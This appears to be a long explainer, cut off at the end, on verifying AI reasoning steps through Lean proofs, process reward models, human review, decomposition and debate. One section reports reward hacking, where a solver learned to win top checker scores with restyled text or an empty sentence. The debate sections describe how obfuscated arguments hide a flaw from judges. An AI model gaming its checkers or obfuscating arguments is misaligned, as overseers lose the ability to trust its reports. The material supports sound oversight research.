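Lean proved 87% of the translated steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME. In a sample of the translations, human readers judged 86% faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. DeepSeek-V3.2 requested about ten checks per AIME problem. At an 80% rate, about two of those ten tested something other than what the model had written, despite the back-translation. Geometry was hardest for the prover. Lean's shared library of mathematics has about 5,800 entries on geometry and more than 56,000 on algebra, so a prover has much less to build on in geometry.

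### Steps written to be checked

Translation is easier if the worker writes its steps in a suitable form from the start. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to do this. Alongside its reasoning in words, the model writes a record for each inference. For the invoice check, one such record might be:

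```
id:            s2
dependencies:  [s1, exchange_rate, conversion_rule]
conclusion:    usd = 181.50
rule:          multiplication
```

A step may have at most four dependencies, which keeps it small. A program turns each record into a separate problem for a prover, with only the declared dependencies as premises. If the worker used a fact without declaring it, the proof normally fails.

During training, the model earned 1.0 for a right answer with every step proved, 0.3 for a right answer with some steps unproved, and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. This is process supervision with a prover as the judge. Chen and colleagues compared it with outcome supervision and with a version in which the model had to write complete Lean proofs. On a set of hard logic puzzles, the results were:

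| Training | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91% | 22% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92% | 33% |
| Records with dependencies | 93% | 76% |

The three versions got almost the same number of answers right, so the final score alone gave no reason to prefer one. The complete proofs worked badly because few were valid, and the valid ones tended to consist of a single all-purpose tactic with little connection to the model's reasoning.

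A language model judged which reasoning was sound, so the last column is an estimate. Chen and colleagues also note that a fully proved set of records doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the model's explanation may contain claims that are missing from the records. The puzzles' premises were already in formal language, while a model reading a contract would first have to translate it.

### A proof of the wrong statement

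A proof can establish that a formula holds even if the formula mistranslates the sentence it came from. Suppose worker 2 wrongly divides by the exchange rate and reports 150 USD. If the model that writes the formulas makes the same mistake, the third formula becomes usd = eur / rate. Since 165 / 1.10 is exactly 150, Z3 and Lean will both accept the step. The total will then be 230 USD, and the pipeline will report that the invoices are within the limit even though the conversion is wrong. This is the same kind of correlated error that can affect a majority vote, and it is most likely when one model does the work and also writes the formulas.

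A translation can also introduce contradictory premises, from which any statement can be proved. If a translation gives the exchange rate as both 1.10 and 1.01, a worker could prove that the invoices come to a million dollars. VeriCoT and LogicTrack therefore test whether their premises are consistent, while Lean accepts contradictory hypotheses without reporting an error.

Even an accurate translation can change the meaning if the sentence and the formula treat missing information differently. Bao and colleagues ran into this when they used Lean to check the labels of a set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether certain claims are true. An ordinary program translated 80 puzzles, with 187 questions, into Lean. Lean then had to prove each claim with the label "true" and disprove each claim with the label "false":

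| Version of the puzzles | True claims that Lean proved | False claims that Lean disproved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| One redundant rule removed | 42 of 42 | none in the sample |
| One essential rule removed | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| A contradictory fact added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

The puzzles and Lean define "false" differently, so Lean's results did not reveal errors in the labels. The puzzles follow the closed-world assumption, which treats a claim as false if it doesn't follow from the facts and rules. In Lean, a claim is false only if its negation can be proved. Removing an essential rule makes a claim impossible to derive but doesn't prove it false, which explains the zero in the third row. The last version is harder to interpret because, with contradictory premises, Lean could in principle prove both a claim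 and its negation. Bao and colleagues now use Lean only to confirm true claims and leave the false ones to a program that applies the rules until nothing new follows.

People often make the closed-world assumption. If a report on a medical trial never mentions a placebo, a reader will probably conclude that the trial didn't use one, but the report's sentences don't entail that. The invoice check likewise assumes there are only three invoices. A proof that the company owes 261.50 USD in total would need this as a premise, and a translator that adds it automatically would hide the assumption that most needs checking.

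Back-translation catches some of these mistakes, though the model that compares the two sentences may miss the same thing the translator missed. For a pipeline that repeats one task, a designer can do better by writing the formulas by hand. If usd = eur × rate is part of the program and the worker fills in only the figures, a person needs to review the formula only once. This isn't possible when every problem needs new formulas, as with most of the mathematics problems given to Safe and HERMES.

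### Fully formal proofs

The gap between sentence and formula is smallest when the problem is formal from the start. Someone still has to write the theorem in Lean, but every later step is already in a language Lean's kernel can check. A reader who trusts the kernel needs to study only the theorem and its definitions, however long the proof is.

AI systems produced several such proofs of major results in late 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The refutation came with a Lean proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, also with a Lean version. Scott Aaronson discussed these proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem states that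 no method using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers.

The first theorem shows that 3-SAT takes less than exponential time, which can still be far too long in practice. The second is about arithmetic, not computer programs in general. Neither settles P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. These limits are easy to find in a Lean proof, because Lean requires an exact statement of what the theorem covers.

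Formal proof also suits software, since a program is already in a formal language. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover chosen security properties. For one library, they show that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This property does not cover longer inputs or programs that run several threads at once, and a program that satisfies it could still compute the wrong result. Claude first had to fix bugs in some libraries, so those proofs apply to the repaired code and not to older copies still in use.

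A fully formal version of the invoice check would begin with the three amounts, the exchange rate and the limit. The proof could show that the total exceeds the limit if those figures are right, but someone would still have to compare them with the invoices.

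## Can a step be checked by another model or by a person?

A solver can't compare a recorded amount with the invoice it came from, because that takes reading. A language model or a person can, and neither needs the step written as a formula. The simplest method is to ask a model. In Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial for programmers, the prompt contains a question, the first few steps of an answer, and a request to judge whether the last of those steps is correct, assuming the earlier ones are. The program then reads the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". In the tutorial's example, 16 people share 96 cookies. All four steps of the solution are correct, but they scored only 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, with the 0.51 going to the step that divides 96 by 16.

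### Process reward models

Researchers can train a model to check steps better. A process reward model estimates at each step of a solution the probability that the work so far is correct, and it learns from solutions with a label on each step. An outcome reward model learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer was right. Either kind can pick the best of many solutions or supply the reward for training the model that writes them.

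*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. Annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that was false or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. Earlier steps counted as correct and later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. The researchers also trained the solver itself to imitate either solutions that people had written or its own solutions that reached the right answer.

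| What the solver imitated | What picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own successful solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own successful solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

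The kind of feedback had little effect on the final answers but a large effect on how often the reasoning behind correct answers contained errors. In one problem, for example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The solution contained the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the right total for two days. The last column is imprecise because raters often disagreed. The 11.4% figure, for example, would be 4.8% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 18.0% if one rater was enough.

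Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's scores agreed with people's step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where a bad step can lead to a highly rated result.

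OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems and at a much larger scale. The team collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed annotators wrong solutions that the current checker had rated highly, because these were the most useful for training it. For each of 500 test problems, the finished checker chose among 1,860 solutions, and its choice was right 78.2% of the time, clearly better than both an outcome reward model and majority voting. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the checker scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

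These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that final answers hardly depend on the kind of feedback. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their smaller experiments, a little process feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and process feedback did better as the amount grew. They also used the checker only to choose solutions, not to train the solver. And they graded only final answers, so they did not measure the hidden errors where Uesato and colleagues had found the clearest benefit.

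To rank whole solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which worked about as well as taking the lowest (78.2% against 77.6%). The two rules can still rank solutions differently, because multiplication penalises length. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 has a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95. One with two steps at 0.95 and one at 0.70 has a product of 0.63 and a minimum of 0.70, so it ranks higher under multiplication even though it contains the most doubtful step.

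### Labels without people

Step labels from people are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) had a model produce them. A program takes a solution up to step t, has the model finish it N times, and counts how often the result matches the known answer:

```
score of step t = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N
```

Scoring every step this way takes a lot of computation. A program can instead search for the first error by testing the middle step and continuing in the half that must contain it, as *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains. A solution with 16 steps then needs about four tests.

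Labels of this kind were useful in *Math-Shepherd*. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with the checker providing the reward raised its accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%. Using the checker to select solutions as well raised it to 43.5%.

However, the score measures how likely the solution is to reach the right answer, not whether the step itself is correct. In the invoice check, worker 2's wrong figure of 185.10 USD leads to a total of 265.10, which is still over the limit of 250. Every continuation that adds correctly reaches the right verdict, so the wrong step can get a perfect score. A correct step can also score badly if the model is too weak to finish from there.

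One remedy, in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), is to have a second model look for steps whose errors were corrected without comment in the continuation, and to relabel those steps as incorrect. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a stricter filter, which keeps a solution only if the sampling method and a judging model agree on where the error is. Only about 40% of 860,000 examples passed, but a checker trained on those found errors much better than one trained on all the sampled labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several checkers and found that the one trained with large-scale step annotation was still the best at locating errors.

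### How well checkers find errors

The standard test is *ProcessBench* (2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. The checker must name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Later steps don't count because, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains, it is unclear whether a step is right when it builds on a mistake. If a is the checker's accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on correct ones, its score is

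```
F = 2ab / (a + b)
```

A checker that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A solution can also contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Among solutions with right answers, people found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for the easiest problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest.

*ProcessBench* has become too easy to show how well checkers judge solutions from stronger models. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to olympiad-level problems. They tested 29 checkers on these solutions. One of the best process reward models, from the Qwen team, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5, which writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict,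 scored 69.7 on *Hard2Verify*.

Checkers can fail by rejecting sound steps (false alarms) or by accepting wrong ones (missed errors). The rates below are for grading single steps, and follow from two averages that Pandit and colleagues report:

| Checker | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 21% |

The weaker checkers accepted nearly every step, so they look reliable when most steps are right but fail to catch the wrong ones. These models are from 2025, and the best current ones probably miss fewer errors.

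A checker with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a pipeline has 1,000 steps, 10 of them wrong, and a checker with Gemini's rates. The checker would catch about 8 of the errors and reject about 117 correct steps, so about 15 of every 16 rejections would be mistaken. On easier steps both rates should be lower, but errors would be rarer too. Having the controller ask the worker again after each rejection costs a little money, but having a person look into each one may use up most of the time the checker was supposed to save.

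*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) argues that missed errors are worse for a human reader than false alarms, because the reader must search the entire text to find a missed error, while a false alarm only lengthens the list of warnings. In its test on 13 long chains of thought, GPT-5 with a standard prompt found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of its warnings were justified. A tool designed to miss fewer errors found 80%, with 31% of its warnings justified. If those averages held for 100 faulty sentences, the tool would find 14 more of them but give about 110 more warnings.

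Giving a checker more time to reason helps more than asking it repeatedly. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, from low to high, its score for grading steps rose from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly changed its score. The form of the question also affects the result. Gemini found the first error more reliably when asked to grade every step (63) than when asked to name the first error directly (52), but an open model from ByteDance did worse when grading every step.

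There is much less evidence outside competition mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested its checker on research papers whose authors had disclosed errors. The checker found every disclosed error in more of the papers than the baseline did. Its false alarms are hard to count because some may be real errors that the authors never noticed. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the first-error test to physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and logic. In medicine and law, people may disagree about whether a step is wrong, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats as an open question whether checkers trained on mathematics will work in such fields. The exam results of Lightman and colleagues are mildly encouraging, since their checker beat voting in chemistry by 80.0% to 71.7%, but those questions had short, definite answers.

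### Training against a checker

A checker that only selects among finished solutions can be misled only if one of them happens to exploit its weaknesses. When the checker's scores are used to train the solver, the solver learns to produce whatever scores highly, whether or not it is correct, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on hard competition problems, using only scores from a process reward model as the reward. When that reward model was Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

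To find out what earned the higher scores, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The model scored 0.25 before training, so 43% of the gain came from style.

Training against a Qwen checker failed differently. This checker scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step. Within 100 rounds of training, the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no wrong step. In a separate test, deleting the question from the checker's input lowered its scores by only 0.07 on average, so its scores evidently depended little on whether the steps answered the question.

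A model this small could solve almost none of the problems to begin with, so its collapse into a single empty sentence is better evidence than its low accuracy. Training against a checker can also improve a model, as it did in *Math-Shepherd*. Uesato and colleagues optimized much less strongly against their checker than Tiwari and colleagues did, training a solver for at most five rounds to imitate the highest-scoring of 96 candidates at each step. The solver's rate of wrong final answers fell from 14.1% to 12.9%, with no clear change in hidden errors.

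Uesato and colleagues also expected step rewards to ease Ought's worry that a system would corrupt the measurement of its outcomes. If the reward depends only on how each step is judged, the system gains nothing by tampering with how people measure later outcomes. But the checker still has blind spots, and Tiwari and colleagues show how quickly a model can find them during ordinary training.

Most defences limit how much depends on the step scores:

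- The final answer can stay in charge. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a scheme in which every right answer earns the full reward and a wrong one earns partial credit, based on the share of steps before the first error. An empty sentence could then never beat a right answer.
- Developers can use step scores to filter the training examples and leave the reward to the final answer. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the average of the step scores worked better for this than the minimum, which one badly scored step can ruin, or the sum, which favours long solutions.
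- A program can replace the learned checker where the form of a step allows it, as in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which derives a check for each operation from the types of data it takes and returns.

Tiwari and colleagues add that developers should test a checker in a short training run before relying on it. The first two defences require known final answers, and the third requires steps that a program can test. A pipeline that reviews contracts or forecasts policy has few of either, and Ought originally wanted process supervision for this kind of work.

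### What people notice

People can read the steps themselves, but it isn't clear that this helps them judge the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to competition problems were right, with or without its written solution. The students were correct 83.6% of the time with the answer alone (127 of 152 judgements) and 80.9% with the solution (123 of 152), so the solutions made no real difference to students who could mostly work out the problems themselves. Language models that had to judge without reasoning first went from 55% to 85% correct when they saw the solution. Written steps seem to help judges who could not have solved the problems themselves.

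The study also suggests that errors get harder to see as models improve. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to write solutions that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For one open model, the judges spotted 72% of the wrong answers they had at first accepted, but only 60% after the developers trained the model further on preferences between replies. Rewriting the solutions to point out where they conflicted with the model's other attempts helped, but rewriting them in another style didn't.

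In other fields, reading an AI's reasoning can make people trust it too much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied tutoring decisions in which an AI system made suggestions, some of them wrong. Written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow the wrong suggestions. When people saw both reasoning and highlighted text, experienced tutors decided wrongly in 72% of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong, and people recruited online did so in 84%.

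The layout of the steps also affects whether readers find errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students solutions to school problems, either as plain text or in interactive form. Students named the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with a clickable diagram of the steps. They also judged more solutions correctly with the diagram (85.6%, against 73.5% with text), but this measure is less informative because nine in ten solutions contained an error, so calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Students took about a minute per solution in both formats (64.7 seconds with text and 57.9 with the diagram, not a significant difference).

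Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people the same problems solved in six formats. One format was a plain chain of thought, and another split the problem into ordered sub-problems, much like a pipeline's record. People most often chose the sub-problem format as the best for critical evaluation, yet they saw errors in 20.8% of correct solutions in that format, compared with 7.7% for the plain chain. They found the planted error about equally well in both (90.5% and 95.5%). Each person judged each format only once, so the false alarms probably amount to 5 out of 24 and 2 out of 26. The difference may be due to chance, but the study provides no evidence that splitting a solution into sub-problems makes it easier to check.

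A person can check a school problem of four to seven steps in a minute. The mathematicians who graded *Hard2Verify* averaged about 16 minutes a step, spending over 500 hours on 1,860 steps, including three rounds of review. People can therefore check samples of a long pipeline's work, or the steps a program has flagged, but hardly all of it.

### Steps that are easier to check than to do

Pandit and colleagues asked whether checking is easier than solving. They compared the share of steps that a model got right with the share of its own steps that it graded correctly, and the share graded correctly was nearly always higher. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two shares would be equal for a model that accepted every step without checking. The result shows only that the models flagged more wrong steps than right ones. Models that were bad at finding errors also tended to be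 bad at solving such problems, which suggests that a checker needs some ability to solve the problems itself.

Checking a step can be difficult even with a correct solution for reference. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gives an example in which a student takes six steps and the reference solution takes three, with different variables, so a checker can't compare them line by line. The paper proposes that a model first write a corrected version of the student's solution, then compare it with the original.

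A step is easiest to check when it contains something the checker can test on its own. The checker can substitute a proposed solution back into its equation, or look up a quotation in its source. In the invoice check, a worker that reads an amount from a scanned page could also record where on the page it found the figure, so that a person could check it in a few seconds.

Omissions are much harder to catch. In one *Hard2Verify* solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs. In another, Claude split a proof into cases and left one out. The ByteDance model accepted both steps because everything written in them was plausible. Lightman and colleagues show a similar failure by their own checker. In the problem, two people exchange balls of five colours, and the solution counts five ways to end up with matching bags. There are ten, because the second person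 has two balls of the same colour to choose from. The checker missed this error, which a reader can notice only by redoing the count.

A checker can also miss an error when a step reports that something is absent. Most of Elicit's early errors about how well participants kept to their treatment were false reports that the paper didn't include this information. A checker that sees only the passage the worker saw would agree each time. To find the mistake, it would have to read the whole paper, which the step was meant to avoid.

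## If every step passes its check, is the answer right?

A checker that looks at one step at a time can't notice work that the pipeline never did. Suppose the controller in the invoice check forgets to pass on the invoice for 45 EUR:

| Step | Work given to the worker | Result | Correct for its input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the euro invoices (120 EUR) | 120 EUR | Yes |
| 2 | Convert the sum to dollars | 132 USD | Yes |
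| 3 | Add the dollar invoice | 212 USD | Yes |
| 4 | Compare the total with the limit of 250 USD | Within the limit | Yes |

The real total is 261.50 USD, so the verdict is wrong. Neither voting on each step nor a proof in Lean would help, because no step contains an error.

### What must hold besides the steps

Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, worked out when correct parts do guarantee a correct whole. Their system, DecoVal, helps people judge whether a database query written by a language model answers the user's question. It cuts the query into blocks, which are smaller queries with a sub-question each. A block is correct if it answers its sub-question, assuming that its inputs match their descriptions. If every block is correct, so is the whole query, provided that three conditions hold:

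- The blocks, put back together, always give the same results as the original query.
- Each block's description of its inputs matches what the earlier blocks were meant to produce, and anything else it takes for granted follows from the database's rules or from the earlier sub-questions.
- The last block's sub-question is the user's question.

The invoice run breaks the second condition. Step 2 treats 120 EUR as the sum of all the euro invoices, but step 1 added only what the controller gave it.

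DecoVal meets the first condition because ordinary code cuts up a query that already exists, using rules that preserve its meaning. A pipeline that starts from a question has no finished original to compare with. Its designer therefore has four things to check besides the steps:

| What to check | How it could fail in the invoice check | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The split covers the whole problem | The controller drops the 45 EUR invoice | Count the invoices received and the invoices used |
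| The premises are true | The exchange rate is a month old | Compare the rate with its source |
| Each worker had the context it needed | One invoice is a refund, but the worker sees only the amount and adds it | Have a second worker read the full invoice |
| Recomposition uses the results properly | The last step compares the unconverted 165 with the limit | Check the units, and trace each figure to the step that produced it |

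*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives an example of a bad split. The task was to find the mother of Hugh Montgomerie's father. A weak controller started with Hugh's mother instead, and a small model correctly found that she was Anne Livingstone. The controller then asked for her parents. Its final answer, Helenor Hay, was wrong even though the search results were accurate. With a stronger controller, the same small model found the right person, Margaret Montgomerie.

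A false premise can do the same damage. In an example from *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), a model was asked for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. Its first step wrongly named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, and its second gave a birth date for Parkinson. A checker that assumes the earlier steps are correct would pass the second step, so only the check of the first step could catch the error. The model got the date right when it answered directly.

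### The compositionality gap

A model can also answer every part of a question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues (2022) defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly. They found a gap of about 40% for GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

The gap has since narrowed, most clearly in some models that reason in writing before they answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth:

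| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o, then o4-mini, which reasons first | 49% → 18% |

Size helped less and less, and Llama 3 did not improve at all between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Newer models can combine more facts without writing anything down. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The figures include any questions whose parts the model didn't know, so they don't directly measure how often models fail to combine facts they do know.

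The merging step of a pipeline is easier because its prompt contains the partial results. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps three large open models with reasoning switched off. The models correctly combined two facts from memory in 37% to 64% of cases, although they could recall each fact. When the prompt stated the two facts, they succeeded every time. With three stated facts they were right at least 94% of the time, but with six the best model dropped to 29% and the other two to chance. A designer can allow for this by merging a few results at a time, or by letting the merging worker write out its reasoning.

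Small models may need more help than that. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model all the facts for a set of puzzles about family trees, positions and numbers. In 36 puzzles, the model answered every sub-question correctly, but it still got the main question wrong in about 32 of them. In their main tests, where models relied on facts from memory, having the models write out their reasoning cut the rate of such failures to between a fifth and a third of what it had been.

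Many failures in working pipelines also occur when the steps' results are combined. In *PRoH* (2025), a system that answers questions from a network of linked facts, 43% of errors came from writing the final answer and 33% from planning how to split the question. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared several ways of dividing a decision about value-added tax among workers. In one arrangement that gave workers broad jobs, 30 of 49 failures began where a worker had to decide which jurisdiction applied. The finest split reduced these to 6, but 39 of its 46 failures began at the last step, where one worker with a narrow job had to reconcile the other workers' records.

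### When to multiply confidences

In Ought's cookie problem, the four correct steps scored 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to only 0.18. More steps would usually make the product smaller, so Ought asked how anyone could be confident in a long argument.

Multiplication does give the probability that all the steps are correct. Each of Ought's scores took the earlier steps as correct, so it is a conditional probability, and by the rules of probability

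```
P(all correct) = P(1) · P(2 | 1) · P(3 | 1, 2) · P(4 | 1, 2, 3)
```

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. The problem in the puzzle comes from the scores. A checker that gives 96/16 = 6 a probability of 0.51 is badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often such steps are right, and multiplying four such scores makes the error worse. For the product of four equal scores to reach 0.95, each score would need to be about 0.987.

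In other situations multiplication is the wrong rule:

- **Scores given separately.** If the checker doesn't assume that the earlier steps are right, the product is valid only for independent errors. Otherwise the scores only set limits. With Ought's four numbers, the probability that all the steps are correct could be anything from 0 to 0.51.
- **Separate lines of evidence.** Suppose three independent arguments each have a 70% chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, whereas the product is 34%.
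- **Confidence in the answer.** A solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer, so the product may be too low. It may also be too high, because it covers only the steps that someone wrote down. In the run with the missing invoice, every factor is 1.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes arguments that defeat step-by-step checking even when every confidence is well calibrated. Barnes and Christiano were testing debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two debaters defend different answers and break their arguments into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can decide. In the tests, people played all the roles, and a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which has a fatal error that nobody can locate.

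They show how to build one in formal logic. Suppose the claim F is false. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and that nobody can settle, and makes two claims:

```
(1) A
(2) if A, then F
```

Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but finding out which one requires settling A. The debater then splits each claim similarly, using a new unsettled statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

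If exactly one of 1,024 claims is false and a careful checker can't tell which, the checker is right to give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 37% chance that the conclusion, which needs every claim to be true, is correct, even though it is certainly false. Multiplying assumes the errors are independent, but here they are completely dependent, because if the other 1,023 claims are true, the last one must be false. Spot checks don't help much either, since reading 100 claims at random finds the false one only about 10% of the time.

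An honest argument looks much like an obfuscated one of the same length to the judge. In both cases, one debater insists that a flaw is unlikely, the other insists that there must be one somewhere, and nearly every step that anyone examines holds up. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust some artificial examples. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no way to tell these from honest ones. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

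In a pipeline, this can happen without any dishonesty. A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post describes the equivalent in amplification, where a problem is split into questions that include some the model can't answer. A reader can't always tell such a split from a good one without going through the whole tree of questions. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to still hold with a few flaws.

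### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a form of debate for robust arguments. One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. They then continue as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
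2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat the process with it.
4. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it.

The prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more when the error is larger. The error is the difference between the estimator's probabilities and its next set of probabilities or, in the last round, the person's judgement. The prover also gains at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

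The estimator can therefore win without finding the flaw. Suppose one of the prover's ten sub-claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks, this estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

An estimator could also defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting every sub-claim. To rule this out, the honest prover needs a stable argument. Suppose each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

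```
P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε
```

For example, suppose a prover argues that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. Overturning that majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If those errors fall at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. In a chain of q steps that must all be right, one error in a random step always breaks the conclusion, and each step has a 1/q chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is q.

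For a debate with d levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results:

- An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to its share of right answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. This estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover. The result holds even for unstable arguments.

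Under these conditions, the prover does best by answering correctly. Training would need roughly ρ^d debates to produce a useful signal, or about 1,000 with ρ = 4 and five levels. A chain with ten sub-claims at each of five levels would need about 100,000 debates. The whole argument has that many steps, so debate would save little over reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

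These results concern average rewards in training, so they don't guarantee that any single answer is right. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. Experiments with language models have not yet shown whether training finds a suitable estimator.

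### Overlapping checks

A pipeline can also check the same step in several combinations. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analysed this with mathematics from error-correcting codes, which recover lost parts of a message. Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 contains a slip, turning 2k + 2j into 2(k + j + 1). Checkers of single steps approve steps 1 and 2 but give no verdict on 3 and 4. Other checkers look at groups of steps:

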